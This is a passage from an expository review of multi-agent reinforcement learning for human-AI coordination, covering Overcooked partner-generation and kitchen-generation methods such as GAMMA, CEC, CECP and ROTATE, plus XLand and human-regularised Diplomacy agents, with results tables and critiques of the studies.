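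In free play, people preferred the new agent by a clear margin. When they played for points, it did about as well as the other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever added tomatoes to a pot where someone had started tomato soup.

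The agent still maximises the game's score. It learned to help with tomato soup because the finished soup earns points. One of the scripted partners in the study kept putting onions on the counters, which earns nothing. Training rewards the agent for scoring despite such a partner, but not for helping that partner with the onions.

### A model that generates partners

All these methods produce a limited list of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can generate new ones. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, z, that summarise how a player behaved. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximises

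E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history) ] − βD(q(z | game), N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, D measures how much the encoder's output, q, differs from a standard normal distribution. This penalty keeps the codes close together, so a randomly drawn z is likely to produce a sensible player. A code between those of two recorded players can produce a blend of their styles.

The researchers trained the model on 100,000 games between members of an existing population. A new agent then learned by reinforcement learning, with a newly generated partner in each game. In another version, which they call human-adaptive, they drew the codes from a distribution centred on the average code of recorded human games and adjusted the model to fit those games.

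Eighty people recruited online tested nine agents in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, and the other was a harder variant in which the team can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. The table shows average scores.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, original method | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen, original method | Two-soup kitchen, with GAMMA |
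|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA significantly improved the score in six of the eight direct comparisons. The exceptions were the MEP population in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64) and the human games in the two-soup kitchen, where the score fell. The human-adaptive version had the highest score in both kitchens, but in the two-soup kitchen its lead over an agent trained with a simple cloned model was not significant (p = 0.43).

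In both kitchens, agents trained with that cloned model scored far higher than FCP agents, the reverse of DeepMind's finding. The two studies used different populations and clones. Liang and colleagues built their FCP population from eight training runs, a quarter of DeepMind's number, and had more human games. Which method works better evidently depends on the effort put into each and on the kitchen.

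The CoMeDi population never learned to make tomato soup. Liang and colleagues explain that a cook making onion soup and one making tomato soup can together ruin a pot irreversibly, which makes CoMeDi less likely to include both strategies. Mixed-play may be the reason, because it rewards a convention for recovering after its moves have been mixed with another's, and a ruined pot makes recovery impossible. If so, mixed-play, which is meant to prevent sabotage, also excluded a legitimate strategy. GAMMA could not restore the missing strategy because its model's training data contained no examples of tomatoes being used.

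### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws partners at random, so the agent spends many games with partners it can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add an adversary, a small network that chooses the code z. If the adversary tried only to lower the team's score, it would look for useless partners. It instead maximises the agent's regret:

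regret = J(partner, partner) − J(partner, agent)

The partner's score when paired with a copy of itself shows what it can achieve when coordination goes well. In the following made-up example, an adversary that minimises the score would choose the idle partner, while an adversary that maximises regret would choose the capable partner.

| Partner | Score with its own copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
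|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Passes onions across the counter | 100 | 40 | 60 |

As the agent learns to work with the capable partner, its regret falls and the adversary switches to another partner. The partner model stays frozen, so the adversary can choose among the players the model can generate but cannot train them to sabotage the game. When the researchers tried an adversary that only minimised the score, it settled on partners that accomplished little, including one that stood in a corner.

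Forty people each played six rounds with different agents. In the two-soup kitchen, the new method scored 38% higher than the previous best, GAMMA with an MEP population. In Counter Circuit, its score was not significantly different from those of GAMMA or MEP alone.

Chaudhary and colleagues think all three agents were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because their human-adaptive agent scored 91 there and GAMMA with an MEP population scored 81. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test the human-adaptive agent, so their method is the best of the tested methods that use no human data, though it tied in Counter Circuit.

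The statistical tests in both studies probably overstate how certain the results are. Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for one comparison. Data from forty people playing six rounds each could hardly give a value that small unless the test treated many measurements from the same game as independent. The large differences in the two-soup kitchen are probably real, but the smaller ones are less certain.

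### Does more variety lead to better coordination?

The usual argument for variety is that a more varied population is more likely to include someone like the person the agent will meet. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose the agent scores at least C with every partner, and a person's action probabilities always stay within a fraction ε of those of one partner. The agent's expected score with that person over T steps is then more than

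C(1 − ε)ᵀ

This guarantee shrinks quickly, to less than 2% of C for a game of 400 steps and ε = 0.01. People surely differ from any simulated partner by more than 1%, so the evidence for training with varied partners has to come from experiments.

Results in Hanabi show that some kinds of variety are of little use. A population of self-play Hanabi agents is extremely varied by CoMeDi's measure, because the agents' private codes clash. Yet when paired with the human proxies in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with such a population, scored far below Off-Belief Learning, which doesn't use a varied population. An agent that learns to respond to many private codes does not necessarily learn the code that people use.

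Pushing for more variety can also make an agent worse. Without its mixed-play safeguard, CoMeDi can make its conventions as incompatible as possible, and it scored 2.48 with people, compared with 3.68 with the safeguard. Yu and colleagues found that a pool of 54 partners worked worse than a filtered pool of 36 in two of three kitchens, because many of the extra partners were near-duplicates. In DeepMind's experiments, adding different network designs to a population that already included past versions of its agents did not improve results.

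The range of human behaviour may also be narrower than these methods assume. Sarkar and colleagues compared the situations in their human games with the eight conventions that CoMeDi found. One convention was clearly the best match in about half of these situations. The first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, accounted for 50% of those matches, and the third for 25%. Three of the eight never matched. Most participants mainly followed the first convention, but five of the 25 mainly followed another, and an agent that could play only the first would have worked poorly with them.

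Variety therefore seems to help when it covers what people do, including their mistakes. The human-adaptive version of GAMMA supports this. It concentrates on partners near the human average, a narrower range than the full model offers, and it scored 10 points more in Counter Circuit than GAMMA with the same MEP population. Part of the gain may come from adjusting the model to human games, since this version made both changes at once.

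A varied population is also of limited use if the agent cannot tell its partners apart. In *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe theory of mind as the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. In Overcooked, an agent with a modest form of this ability could work out from a partner's first few moves that they are making tomato soup. The workshop volume includes a paper by Saeed Hedayatian and colleagues on how theory of mind and the variety of a training population interact in zero-shot coordination.

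Agents with a memory can learn to do this on their own, as in FCP. Liang and colleagues also tried to make the inference explicit by giving the agent its partner's code z. With a new person, the agent would have to estimate z from that person's behaviour. In the two-soup kitchen, this agent learned faster and reached a higher score than the standard one, but its score fell as training continued. The researchers think it had come to depend too much on the details of the encoder, and they left it out of the human study.

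### Partners described in words

If the useful differences between partners are those people would notice, a language model might be able to list them. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) generates training partners from written descriptions.

1. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes many ways of playing it, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot.
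2. The model selects the best proposals. A good one is realistic, relevant to the game and specific enough to recognise.
3. The model writes a short program that plays in the way described.
4. A model that can process images watches the program play and judges whether it fits the description. If not, another model suggests corrections, and the program goes through further rounds of revision.
5. An agent trains with the finished programs and meets the difficult ones more often, as in MEP.

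The researchers measure variety by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between the lists. Descriptions of two cooks who both carry onions would be close together, even if the cooks take different routes. Maximising this distance alone would favour bizarre descriptions, so the second step selects for quality.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the agents in four games with scripted partners they had written in advance without a language model. The PopGen agent had the highest average reward in every game. The next table shows each method's result with its worst partner, averaged over five training runs.

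| Game | PopGen | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.41 | 1.40 (CoMeDi) |
| Collecting food that requires two players | 0.76 | 0.73 (FCP) |
| Hunting rabbits alone or stags together | 1.33 | 1.07 (FCP) |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 11.2 (CoMeDi) |

The advantage is clear only in the hunting game. In the first two games, the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. The Overcooked result has a standard deviation of 44.6, which is larger than the average, so some runs must have done very well and others badly.

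In Overcooked, the PopGen agent divided its time more evenly than the others among filling pots, starting them, collecting soup and serving it. Carrying onions to the pot made up 68% of the CoMeDi agent's actions on these tasks. The PopGen agent's flexibility helps when each partner sticks to one role. But the training and test partners were all programs with fixed ways of playing, which may make the test easier than playing with people. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, none of the 25 participants followed a single convention throughout.

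## 2021 to 2026: training across procedurally generated worlds

The agents in the previous section trained with many partners, but in one kitchen at a time. Such agents often fail to deliver any soup in a kitchen they have not seen. Other researchers generate a new world for each game, as DeepMind did with the mazes in Capture the Flag, usually so that agents can cope with new places. Evidence since 2025 suggests that this also prepares agents to work with new people.

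### Hide-and-seek, XLand and AdA

Open-ended training keeps generating new tasks, worlds or co-players as the agent improves. Competition can do part of this by itself, even when the rules stay the same, because each team's solution gives the other team a new problem. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happened in a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. The hiders earned a reward while no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the search began.

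DeepMind's XLand also generated the tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the company's Open-Ended Learning Team builds each task from three parts:

- a world, which is a 3D landscape with ramps, platforms and coloured objects;
- a goal for each player, made from simple statements such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid", with a reward for every moment the goal is true;
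- co-players, which are other agents with goals of their own.

Random goals produce common-payoff, competitive and mixed-motive games. If two players both want the sphere near the pyramid, they have a common payoff. If one wants it near and the other far away, they compete. Many other combinations of goals give mixed motives.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. The program first tested each proposed task with the agent and a simple control policy, and kept the task if the agent tended to do better than the control policy but had not yet mastered it. Population-based training adjusted the thresholds for keeping a task as the agents improved. The agents eventually played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

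The trained agents could score on almost all the generated test tasks that were possible, and on some hand-made games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The other players in these tests were also agents.

XLand's successor, AdA, added rules that the agent had to discover by experiment, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdA worked out new tasks about as quickly as people did. But neither project tested its agents with human partners. In the AdA study, the people played alone, for comparison, and AdA's partners in the cooperative tests were copies of itself.

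### Following a human guide

Another DeepMind team did bring people into a generated world, as guides. In *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues had agents visit a set of spheres in a particular order, across hilly terrain with obstacles. The order changed from game to game, and the agents could not tell it from the spheres themselves. Five spheres allow 24 different circuits, so following someone who knows the route is much quicker than finding it by trial and error.

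In training, the guide was a program that knew the route and was absent for part of the time, so that the agent had to remember what it had seen. The agent's network also learned to predict the guide's position, which encouraged it to use information about the other player. To measure the result, the researchers compared the agent's score with the guide present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo). With E as the guide's own score, the measure is

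½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the guide scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but can't find the route without the guide scores 0.75, because it earns E in the first condition and half of E in the second. An agent that follows and remembers the route scores 1. Although the trained agents had practiced only with programs, they could follow a human guide and repeat the route after the person had left.

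Following someone is different from helping them. The agent was rewarded for its own visits to the spheres, and the person gained nothing from being followed. Helping also often requires doing something other than what the person is doing. When a cook in Overcooked goes to fetch a plate, for example, a helpful partner puts the next onion in the pot instead of following and getting in the way. But both following and helping begin with treating another player's movements as information.

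### One partner, many kitchens

Another DeepMind study, *Quantifying the Effects of Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), varied worlds and partners separately. It used four games, including versions of Overcooked and Capture the Flag. Training on more generated levels consistently improved results on new levels, though it sometimes worsened results on the training levels. Training with a more varied population helped in some cases but not in others.

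As Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out, McKee and colleagues did not test whether new levels prepare an agent for human partners. Jha and colleagues did. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent only ever plays with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each time. Let S(π, σ, m) be the expected score when policies π and σ play together in kitchen m. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and CEC then maximise different averages:

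FCP: the average of S(π, πₖ, m) over many partners πₖ, in one kitchen m

CEC: the average of S(π, π, m) over many kitchens m

The researchers first compared the two in a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score while they stand on different green squares. Each step slightly lowers their score, so they should get there quickly. In the fixed version, the squares are equally far from both agents, and the agents need to avoid choosing the same one. Self-play agents trained on this version failed with agents from other runs. FCP agents did better, but failed when the squares moved. CEC agents, which had trained with random positions but never with the fixed arrangement, scored 0.931 with partners they hadn't trained with, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly coordinated pair gets.

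For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens.

1. It picks one of the five standard kitchens at random and removes everything except the walls.
2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter in places that a cook can reach.
3. It adds a second set of these on any free stretches of wall.
4. It places the cooks at random. If a wall divides the kitchen, each cook gets one side.
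5. Half the time, it rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees.
6. It discards the kitchen and starts again if the objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen.

The program can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and the second step ensures that the cooks can make soup in all of them. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, as did the agents it was compared with.

The researchers tested the agents with partners from other training runs. CEC agents averaged 131 points in the five standard kitchens, more than self-play or FCP agents that had trained in those kitchens. They also outscored agents trained by Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and a separate network learns to predict its actions. FCP and E3T agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

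Jha and colleagues also gave some CEC agents another 100 million steps of self-play in a single standard kitchen. These fine-tuned agents did better with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen but worse in new kitchens.

### CEC with people

Eighty people recruited online then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each kind of agent, in random order, and answered seven questions after every game.

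People scored more with CEC agents, which had not trained in the kitchen, than with FCP agents, which had (p < 0.001). They scored most with E3T agents, which had also trained there. But they rated CEC agents as the most adaptive, most consistent, most enjoyable and least frustrating. They rated the fine-tuned CEC agents significantly better overall than both the FCP and the E3T agents (p < 0.01).

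Collisions may explain why people's preferences didn't match the scores. CEC agents bumped into people less often than any other agents did, and the researchers noticed that these agents moved out of a person's way even when doing so lowered the score. An agent that adapts to a person's plan will also score less if the plan is poor.

The test kitchens were partly familiar to the CEC agents because the generator used the same walls. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues object in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) that this amounts to training on variants of the test. They retrained CEC agents and tried them in 32 other kitchens, mostly mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of a simple square room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in every 43 games. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests CEC agents cope much better with moved pots and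 counters than with new walls.

### How a new kitchen could help with a new partner

Jha and colleagues think that CEC agents learn general norms. Training in many kitchens should favour habits that work in nearly all of them, such as "keep out of the other cook's way", over habits that work in only one, such as "go to the third square from the left and pick up an onion". The more general habits also suit human partners.

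A simpler explanation is that the agents have seen more states of the game. Gessler and colleagues found that this exposure removes much of the difficulty of playing with strangers, even without new partners, and a kitchen generator provides a huge variety of states. Maps of where the agents went in Counter Circuit fit either explanation. The self-play agents kept to a fixed route and used at most one pot, while the CEC agents moved around the whole kitchen and spent most of their time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter.

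Both explanations imply that varying the world should remove conventions that depend on one layout, but not those that work in every layout. In the friendly corridor, for example, "always step to your own right" works however long or wide the corridor is, so an agent could train in a million corridors and still block a stranger who always steps left.

A variant of the green-square game supports this. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares and let the agents score on either colour, as long as both chose the same one. The table shows average scores with partners from other runs.

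| Training | Fixed positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| CEC | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| FCP | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play | 0.083 | 0.004 |

CEC was still the best method, but it scored less than half as much as it had with one colour. The agents now had to agree on a colour, and training with the squares in different positions does not teach an agent which colour a stranger will choose.

Jha and colleagues also tested whether varying the partner as well as the kitchen would help. They trained E3T agents in generated kitchens, with a partner policy that was half random. These agents averaged 28 with strangers in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC alone. The researchers think that the erratic partner and constantly changing kitchen together made learning too noisy, and that such agents would need larger networks and more training.

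### CECP: varying both

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) successfully combines the two kinds of diversity in a two-stage method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP).

In the first stage, the researchers train several CEC agents separately and save an early, a middle and a late version of each, as in FCP. Six agents in three versions give 18 partners, which they freeze. In the second stage, a new agent plays each game in a random kitchen m with a random partner πₖ, and maximises

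J(π) = E[ S(π, πₖ, m) ]

The new agent also has to predict what will happen next. Its network compresses the game so far into a list of numbers, z, which it uses for two purposes: to choose an action a, and to predict the next state of the kitchen. The penalty for poor predictions is

L = −log p(next state | z, a)

and training maximises J − λL, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The next state depends on the partner's action as well as the agent's own. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, for example, the agent can only predict the number of onions in the pot by anticipating whether the partner will drop it in. Good predictions therefore require z to contain information about the partner. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with strangers clearly fell.

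Their first test was a foraging game with two goals, in which two agents score by reaching the same goal and staying there. As with the coloured squares, the agents have to agree on a choice. All methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved. CEC agents handled new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, CEC agents scored about half as much as CECP agents. One would expect this if training in many worlds leaves some conventions in place.

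Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of difference among their CEC partners in the Coordination Ring kitchen. When a cook stood in a corner holding an onion, some partners preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either direction works in any kitchen with a loop, so training in many kitchens gives an agent no reason to prefer one. This difference is useful for CECP because it gives the final agent partners with different conventions.

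### CECP with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to the Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring kitchen. Everyone played six games of 200 steps, in random order, with agents trained by FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC and CECP. PACE gives an agent an extra reward for identifying what kind of partner it has. All but the CEC and CECP agents had trained in the test kitchens.

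CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens, significantly above every other method. People also rated its agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said the agents got in their way less.

The study did not include GAMMA, the generative method from the previous section, or E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the same two kitchens a year earlier. CECP clearly improved on CEC and on older ways of varying partners in the study, but without those two comparisons, its rank among the best current methods is still unknown. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection to CEC applies here too, because the test kitchens had the same walls as some of the training kitchens.

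CECP agents apparently adjust to their partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot farther away contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually uses the nearest pot and leaves the other for the partner to finish. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot and complete that soup itself.

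The researchers could predict the partner's level of training from z with better than chance accuracy, and the predictions improved during the game. When they applied the same method to games with people, the people it classified as well trained reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak.

### Less varied partners, higher scores

The results also bear on how varied a population needs to be. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differ from one another:

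entropy of the average policy − average entropy of the individual policies

With the subtraction, two corridor agents with opposite conventions score 0.69 and two that each flip a coin score 0, whereas MEP's bonus is the same for both pairs.

| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | All five kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
| FCP | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.309 |
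| MEP | 0.409 | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.493 | 0.429 |

In both kitchens that people played in, CECP's agent scored highest, although CECP's partners were the least varied of the four populations and CoMeDi's were the most varied. A wide range of partners in one kitchen evidently helped less than a narrower range across many kitchens combined with the prediction task.

The comparison doesn't reveal how much each ingredient contributed. An agent trained with CoMeDi partners in generated kitchens would help, but CoMeDi trains its conventions one after another, which would be slow to repeat on that scale. CECP already takes a lot of computation, because every partner needs its own multi-kitchen training. Each of the two stages took about a day on a cluster of data-centre processors. However, the finished agent can go into a new kitchen immediately, while FCP, MEP and CoMeDi need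 a new population for each one.

### Searching for useful kitchens

CEC and CECP draw their kitchens at random, whereas unsupervised environment design looks for worlds that suit the agent's current ability, as XLand's task filter did. An influential method, PAIRED, trains a "teacher" program that builds levels. The teacher's reward is the agent's regret, estimated as a second learner's score on the same level minus the agent's score. The teacher therefore earns no reward for an impossible level, where both learners score zero, and a high reward for a level that only the second learner can solve.

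Ruhdorfer and colleagues built the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge to test whether such methods work for cooperation. A program or a teacher places the walls, pots, onions, plates and serving counters in the training kitchens, some of which may be impossible to cook in. The agents then play in the five standard kitchens, which they have never seen. The table shows their average scores with their own partners.

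| How the training kitchens were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.21 |
| Replaying the most instructive random kitchens (PLR) | 0.68 |
| Editing earlier kitchens step by step (ACCEL) | 0.61 |
| Teacher that maximises regret (PAIRED) | 13.12 |
| The five test kitchens themselves | 216.76 |

PAIRED did best, but it averaged less than one soup per game, and its agents delivered at least two soups in only 15% of games. With unfamiliar partners, they often did little better than a partner that moved at random. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible, and many others required long, inefficient routes. The search methods also tended to settle on simple, open kitchens, which don't prepare an agent for a kitchen with a narrow loop.

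Jha and colleagues' agents scored ten times as much as the other study's agents in the same kitchens, even with partners they hadn't trained with. But they trained for more than seven times as long, only in kitchens where cooking was possible, and with wall layouts copied from the test kitchens. Comparing the two studies suggests that the choice of generator matters more than the method of searching through the kitchens it produces.

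Regret may not be the best guide for cooperation. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach what they needed. Choosing among these kitchens by the team's score produced better agents than choosing by regret.

### Searching for useful partners

The same idea works for partners. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, make a partner by mixing the agent's current policy π with random actions:

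partner = ε × (random policy) + (1 − ε) × π

E3T uses the same formula with a fixed ε, but here the program draws ε at random between 0 and 1 for each partner, and often gives the random part a bias, such as a preference for moving left. It tests many partners in ten games each and trains the agent with those whose scores vary most. If the agent and a partner always fail or always succeed, their scores hardly vary and there is little to learn. Scores vary most when the pair succeeds about half the time, which is also when the rule x(1 − x) for choosing opponents in competitive self-play gives the highest weight.

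In a user study with 12 people and three fixed kitchens, agents trained this way scored higher than self-play, MEP and E3T agents, and people rated them as more adaptive and less frustrating. The study is small, though each person played with every agent in every kitchen.

The researchers then searched for kitchens and partners together, in a version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge with five-by-five grid kitchens. The agents played with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens.

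| Method | Training kitchens | Training partners | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC | Random | Own copy | 23.9 |
| E3T with selected kitchens | Selected | Half random (ε = 0.5) | 44.0 |
| Random search | Random | Random ε | 49.9 |
| Joint search | Selected | Selected | 58.9 |

Most of the improvement over CEC came from simply varying the partner, which raised the score from 23.9 to 49.9. Selecting the kitchens and partners added another 9 points. The gain from varying partners conflicts with Jha and colleagues' finding that noisy partners ruined CEC. The test partners may explain some of the difference, because they included programs that moved at random or stood still, and training with noisy partners prepares an agent well for those. The joint version was not tested with people.

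### ROTATE and the problem of sabotage

Mixing in random actions produces clumsy partners, but not partners with a well-developed convention of their own. ROTATE trains new partners for that purpose. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, alternate between two phases. In the first, they train a teammate to maximise the agent's regret:

regret = J(teammate, best response) − J(teammate, agent)

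The best response is a separate policy that trains alongside the teammate and shows how well a partner could do with it. In the second phase, the agent trains with teammates chosen at random from all those produced so far. Without the older teammates, the agent did worse in five of six tasks, presumably because it forgot earlier conventions.

A teammate can also raise the agent's regret by sabotage. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The best response to this robot is to keep a safe distance, which scores well, so the robot looks competent. An agent that comes too close scores nothing more, whatever it does, so it has little chance to learn anything about cooking together.

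As the previous section described, Chaudhary and colleagues limited sabotage by searching only among players that a frozen model could generate. ROTATE instead changes the teammate's objective. It calculates regret from every state the teammate reaches, whether playing with the agent or with the best response, and adds a reward for how well the best response could do from there. The chef no longer benefits from blocking the kitchen, because even an ideal partner couldn't score there.

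The researchers checked this in a five-round game where each player chooses heads, tails or sabotage. Matching on heads or tails scores 1, and sabotage by either player scores -1 and ends the game. Teammates trained to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the possible situations. ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

No policy can remove all regret. In the friendly corridor, for example, if one stranger always steps right and another always steps left, no policy can pass both at the first attempt. A method that trained only on the worst current partner could get stuck on such cases, which is one reason ROTATE draws its teammates evenly.

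Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods, including FCP and CoMeDi, in the five standard kitchens and a food-collecting game. They tested the methods with 9 to 13 trained or hand-written partner agents per task. ROTATE had the best average in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can work almost independently. There, training with an adversary that only minimised the score produced a better agent.

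Teammates that were too helpful were also poor training partners in some kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the agent did better with its training partners as the researchers increased the reward for competence, but its scores with new partners were highest at an intermediate reward.

ROTATE takes a lot of compute because each round trains a new teammate and a new best response from scratch. An inaccurate best response also distorts the estimate of regret. The kitchens stay fixed during training, so a new kitchen would require repeating the whole procedure. Wang and colleagues also tested ROTATE with human proxies, where it matched or beat the other methods, but they do not report a study with people.

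## 2021 to 2026: adapting competitive agents to human allies

Overcooked and Hanabi are cooperative games. Other researchers started with games and tasks in which the players' interests at least partly conflict, and changed the agents so that people could work with them. Much of this research began with Diplomacy, a board game that is very hard to win without allies.

### Diplomacy without human data

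In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Support works only if it exactly matches the move the other player ordered, so allies have to choose the same plan.

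If the game ends in a draw, a player with C supply centres scores

C² / (sum of the squares of all seven players' centres)

The players' scores always add up to 1, so seven equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%. Even with this fixed total, the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply to seven players.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent for the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk. The researchers, at Facebook's AI laboratory, trained DORA by self-play, without using any human games.

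1. A network proposes some promising sets of orders for each player.
2. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among these proposals, using a second network to estimate how good each resulting position would be.
3. It makes small changes to the best proposals. If a changed version does better against the equilibrium, the program adds it and computes the equilibrium again.
4. The players act on the result, and both networks learn from it.

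The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand without limit. Its average score was 78% after a correction for luck. An opponent trained to exploit DORA still beat it in 86% of games, much as the Go adversaries beat KataGo.

In the full game, one agent played with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The third agent in the table started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

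| One player | Six other players | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the other run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was slightly below average among human-like players, and SearchBot was almost helpless among DORAs, as one would expect if each group follows its own conventions. The two DORA runs also did badly with each other, so SearchBot's weakness alone doesn't explain the results. The fifth row suggests that human data can lead self-play to conventions that suit human-like players, but the researchers got this result only by freezing the network that proposed orders and stopping the training early.

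### A penalty for departing from human play

If self-play drifts away from human conventions, a designer can make drifting costly. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, from 2021, introduced this idea for planning in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi. The agent needs a human model τ, usually a clone of recorded play, that gives the probability τ(a) of each action a. If Q(a) is the expected reward for the action, the agent chooses its policy π to maximise

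Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent acts exactly like the human model and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The weight λ sets how much the divergence counts.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. Every action must therefore have the same marginal value, which means that

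Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from what a person would probably do and shifts towards actions with higher rewards.

Suppose a Diplomacy player has three options. The numbers are made up, but the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Action | Human model | Expected reward | Agent, λ = 0.1 | Agent, λ = 0.02 |
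|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 69% | 0.3 | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Support a neighbour's attack | 30% | 0.5 | 71.3% | 16.8% |
| Make an unusual attack | 1% | 0.6 | 6.5% | 83.2% |

With the larger λ, the agent usually supports its neighbour, which people often do and which has a higher expected reward than holding. With the smaller λ, it mostly makes the unusual attack because the expected reward is 0.1 higher. If λ were huge, the agent would copy the human model, including the mistake of holding too often, and if λ were close to zero, it would always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

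An action's expected reward also depends on how the other players act. The unusual attack may have an expected reward of 0.6 only if a neighbour responds in a way that self-play agents have learned but people have not. Applying the penalty to every player during self-play corrects for this, because the agent then learns what rewards to expect when playing with human-like players.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained agents called Diplodocus this way. They drew each player's λ at random from several values, because some people follow the usual patterns more closely than others. Diplodocus used a low λ when choosing its own orders, so it could expect the other players to act like people while making fewer human mistakes itself.

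The researchers held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that one of the seven was an AI, but not which one. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

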